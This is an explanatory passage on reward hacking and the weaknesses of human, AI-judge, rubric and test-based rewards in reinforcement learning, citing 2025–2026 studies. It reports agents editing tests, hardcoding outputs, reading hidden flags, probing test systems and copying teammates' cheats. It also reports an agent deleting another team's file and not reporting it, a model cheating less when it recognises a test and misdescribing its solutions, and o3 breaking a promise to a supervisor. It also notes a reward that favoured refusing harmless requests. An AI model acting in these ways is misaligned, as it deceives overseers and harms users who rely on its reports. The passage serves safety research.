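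Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes needn't be perfect. The chatbot's words can't change the simulator's prediction, so the chatbot gains nothing by creating false hopes. This is an advantage over immediate ratings, but the chatbot can still be rewarded for bad advice because its advice affects what the customer does. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a supplement cures chest pain, the chatbot can earn a high rating by recommending the supplement.

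Hindsight comparisons can also favour bad advice when harm is rare but severe. Suppose 10% of people with tightness in the chest have heart disease. A warning causes everyone a loss of 1 point in time and worry. Reassurance causes no loss to healthy people and a loss of 100 points to people with heart disease, so its average loss is 10 points. A judge who learned how each case turned out would still prefer reassurance in 90% of comparisons, and a reward model that couldn't distinguish the cases would score reassurance higher. Ratings that recorded the size of each loss would avoid this, because their average would favour the warning.

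## Alternatives to raw human preferences

Hindsight feedback changes when a judge rates a response. Developers can also change who judges, change what the judge sees, or replace the judge with a program. Ensembles, KL penalties and agreement penalties instead leave a flawed judgement in place and are meant to limit the damage. Each method in the table helps with some of the four premises, but the policy then learns to satisfy a new proxy.

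| Method | Premise it mainly helps with | New proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items, option to abstain | Judgements are stable | Choices of people who hold a view |
| Expert judges, more time | Judgements follow quality | Expert opinion |
| Critiques written by AI | Judgements follow quality | Choices of people who have read the critique |
| AI feedback from written principles | Judgements are stable | An AI's reading of the principles |
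| Rubrics | Judgements follow quality | A weighted checklist |
| Tests and proof checkers | The first three, for correctness only | Passing the check |

None of these methods tests whether approval agrees with later benefit, unless passing the check is all the user needs.

### Better questions and better judges

Repeating some items doesn't make annotators more consistent, but it shows how much of the data is guesswork. An option to abstain can keep some of those guesses out. In the earlier example, guessing on 40% of answers lowered annotators' preference for accuracy from 80% to 68%, so the reward model gave more weight to a friendly tone (a score difference of 0.85) than to accuracy (0.75). If half of the guesses become abstentions, the rate among the remaining answers is

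(0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 72.5%

The score difference for accuracy rises to 0.97, so the reward model now prefers an accurate, unfriendly answer to a friendly, inaccurate one.

Abstaining helps only if people know they are guessing. Someone who believes a confident false statement will choose it rather than abstain. Catching that error takes a judge who knows more or has time to check, like the experts in Wu and Aji's study.

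Experts can disagree too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score, from 1 to 5, research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores and said how confident they were. Before the discussion, one researcher's preference matched those of the other pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Afterward, strongly confident preferences matched 68% of the time. The other pair had taken no part in that researcher's discussion, so the rise can't be explained only by one researcher persuading another. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

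The 15-point rise reflects both discussion and the removal of less confident judgements, which probably concerned harder comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised the estimated agreement to 77% but left just 92 pairs. This filtering is sensible for a test, where clear answers matter most, but a reward model trained only on such pairs would learn little about close cases, although the policy will still produce them.

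### Critiques written by AI

A critique can help annotators who lack the time or knowledge to find an error themselves. A second model lists possible mistakes in the response, and the annotator reads the list before choosing. The hope is that checking a specific suspected mistake is easier than searching for one. For example, an annotator may not realise that the reassuring reply about chest tightness is dangerous, but if the critique raises it, they can quickly look up whether tightness during exertion is a warning sign.

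Suppose annotators choose between a correct answer and a more polished one with a serious error. They notice the error 20% of the time, and when they do, they choose the correct answer. Otherwise they judge by polish and choose the correct answer only 35% of the time. The correct answer wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 48% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to prefer the flawed one. If a critique raises the detection rate to 60%, the correct answer wins 74% of comparisons, and optimisation then moves the policy towards correct answers.

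Critics also invent errors. If the critic convinces annotators that 30% of the correct answers are flawed, and annotators choose the more polished answer when both seem flawed, the correct answer's share falls from 74% to 58%. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that checked code, found more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with it made fewer false reports than it did alone.

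More recent evidence suggests that AI can find faults in work that appears successful. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI agents programming problags on which they could easily cheat by editing the test files or writing the expected outputs directly into their programs. They checked an AI judge against human review and found it highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating. Tests hidden from the agent added little. A policy trained with such a judge would still have an incentive to cheat in less obvious ways.

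### Feedback from AI judges

An AI can also do the whole comparison. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, and a language model picks whichever of two responses better fits one of the principles. Developers then train a reward model on its choices, as they would on annotators' choices. The model doesn't get tired, and developers can ask it the same question several times with the responses in different orders, as DeepSeek did. Anyone can also read the principles, whereas annotators rarely explain what they meant by "helpful".

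The principles still need interpreting. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, an AI turned the value of social harmony into an instruction to avoid correcting people who were wrong. The judge may also share the policy's blind spots, particularly if both learned from similar text.

Training towards written aims can carry over to new situations, though not reliably. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning for traits such as truthfulness, using realistic scenarios, improved results on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. After 100 training steps, the model showed more of the desired traits in subjects that the training hadn't covered. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for these models, which also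 had less room to improve.

*TASTE* tests AI judges on a question with no answer key. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ±10 points, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general agent tests, so general ability doesn't guarantee good judgement of this kind.

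Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those are part of the 92, it chose correctly on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers it. This looks more like a bias than random error, so asking the model again wouldn't help much.

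One objection to *TASTE* is that it measures agreement with opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. If experts' first impressions are a poor guide to which research succeeds, disagreeing with them is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it appears. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Larger tests have a similar problem. For example, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models can recognise sound methods, but their labels come mostly from peer reviews, which they describe as proxies.

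### Rubrics

A rubric splits quality into separate criteria and adds up the points for each. For the message about chest tightness, a doctor might assign 5 points for saying that the symptom can indicate heart disease, 3 for advising the person to see a doctor today, and 1 each for plain language and a kind tone. The reassuring reply would score 2 out of 10, and a blunt but correct warning would score 9. An annotator who preferred the kinder reply would rank them the other way round.

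Scoring responses against a rubric makes it harder for a good general impression to hide a specific fault. It also makes mistakes easier to trace, because developers can see which items earned the marks. But a rubric gives no weight to anything its writer forgot. If it doesn't penalise false claims, for example, a policy can invent a statistic about heart attacks without losing marks. As with any proxy that omits something people value, the drop in quality may appear only after strong optimisation.

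Adding another check doesn't always help. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that look at an image and a question and must answer harmless requests but refuse risky ones. They compared three automatic rewards. The first scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. The second also looked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword search for objects in the image and a penalty for made-up details. A much larger model then judged how many of the responses to unambiguous requests were reward hacking:

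| Model size, in parameters | Form only | Form and answer | Form, answer and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Adding a check of the answer to the reward reduced hacking in models of every size, but adding a keyword check for objects in the image increased it again. A model could earn the extra reward by naming objects without basing its answer on them. Larger models hacked less, but when the reward checked only form, even the largest model did worse on 54.9% of the examples than it had before reinforcement learning.

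On a separate chart-reading task, Yao and colleagues checked the visual evidence with an AI judge instead of keywords, and this time the extra check reduced hacking, from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that a check helps only when it is reliable. That is plausible, but the comparison changes the task as well as the checker. The same large model also supplied both the training reward and the final evaluation, so the policy may partly have learned what this particular judge accepts.

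### Tests and proof checkers

The largest change is to remove opinion from the reward altogether, by running code against tests or comparing a final answer with the known correct one. A proof checker such as Lean goes further and verifies that every step of a proof follows from the rules. The reward is typically 1 for passing and 0 for failing.

These checks return the same result every time, and flattery or a confident tone can't change it. The first two premises therefore largely hold for the kind of correctness the check measures, and a check that fully captures the task also remains reliable under optimisation. Proof checkers come closest to this, because a persuasive argument with one invalid step gets no reward. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, so if someone has translated the problem wrongly, the policy can earn full reward for proving the wrong statement.

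Software tests leave much more room for error. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list, and the reward depends on tests with three example lists. A program that stores those three answers passes every test but can't sort any other list. In an extreme case from Yao and colleagues, the reward on the chart task checked only the format of the response. That reward rose 4.7-fold during training, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

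*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent proves success by submitting a hidden piece of text called a flag. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but an audit of every run found that they had solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. In the other passes, they had searched the internet for published solutions, read the flag from the test system's files or used similar shortcuts. If a developer had used passing as the training reward, 37% of the rewarded runs would have reinforced cheating.

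The strictest anti-cheating instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more after an anti-cheating instruction. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test system, which a developer who blocked only web searches would have missed.

Cheating can also spread between agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, as did 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. A reviewer that detects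 every cheat may therefore act too late to stop the spread if other agents can read the rejected solution.

Those agents had already finished training. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained models in four environments with deliberate loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to. This is hard to detect in ordinary training. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable. He instead plants loopholes whose use a program can detect. This method measures the exploitation of planted loopholes well, but a model may also find others.

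### Cheating by the newest models

The newest models from some companies cheat much less. The AI safety company Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them, and records the share of runs in which the agents cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both measured after their release in November 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

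The range across all 20 models was far wider. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one failure in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

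These results show that training on checkable rewards doesn't have to cause frequent cheating, since the best models all come from companies that use reinforcement learning heavily. It's unclear from the results which change in training reduced the cheating. Low rates on a single test also aren't new, as the much older Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

A more serious concern is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on one task, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also described some of its solutions falsely,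 which at first made correctly flagged cheating look like a false alarm. The work took a few days and is presented as tentative, and the shortcut test used a single task. Still, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test may partly reflect the model's recognition of the test.

### When models follow the grader

A model that cheats less on tests may still not care about the task. Reward hacking is a behaviour, whereas reward-seeking is a reason for behaviour: the model does something because it believes that the grader, the process that scores its work, will reward it. A reward-seeking model with a good grader may never hack, and a model with no concept of a grader could still skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit.

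Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. Watching a model do good work can't reveal its reason, so they changed what it believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as fake news articles and company memos, describing a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style.
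2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared the styles they used.

If each copy uses the style it believes the grader likes, the model is following the grader rather than the users. The test requires the grader and the users to want different styles, because a model that learned only what the grader liked might reasonably assume that users wanted it too. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and an invented European law.

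They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly against each of the other three authorities. The models' preferences changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the increase doesn't seem to come from a general tendency to absorb the documents more fully.

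The researchers then made the conflict about honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise in nearly 87% of cases before it was trained on any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded task completion didn't create the dishonesty. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty almost eliminated it. This is good news as long as the grader rewards honesty and the model believes it does, but the same model may stop being honest if it concludes that nobody is checking.

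Training a model to hack also made it follow the grader more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two open models that passed coding tasks by changing the tests. On one style choice, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the hacking version shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the increase was much smaller, from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues think the training taught a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, not just a few tricks.

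The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, so it may not hold elsewhere. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and did not find the effect.

One possible reason for such differences is how varied the training is. Højmark and colleagues point out that trying to satisfy the grader scores well in many environments. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still take over if the training is varied enough.

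A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose that on one kind of task, a useful habit appears in 10% of responses and reward-seeking in 0.01%, and that both receive the same reward. If training uses only that task, both grow equally fast, and the habit stays 1,000 times as common. If the same training instead covers ten kinds of task, each needing its own habit, each habit grows during only a tenth of the training, while reward-seeking grows throughout. If a full run multiplies a strategy's weight by e^10, or about 22,000, a tenth of a run multiplies it by e, or about 2.7. Reward-seeking then ends up about eight times as common as the habit.

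This calculation assumes that reward-seeking carries over perfectly between tasks and that useful habits don't carry over at all. But careful reading and honest effort also help with many tasks, so varied training could favour them too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help researchers test such arguments. The question matters because training is already very varied. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on about 2.2 million tasks in 147 environments, from software to finance and healthcare.

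Better graders alone may not remove reward-seeking. If the grader is always right, a model that optimises for the grader's approval and a model that optimises for doing the task well earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the second. The same applies when the grader is a reward model fitted to human preferences. The two models behave differently only where the grader is wrong or absent, and where it is wrong, it rewards the model that optimises for its approval.
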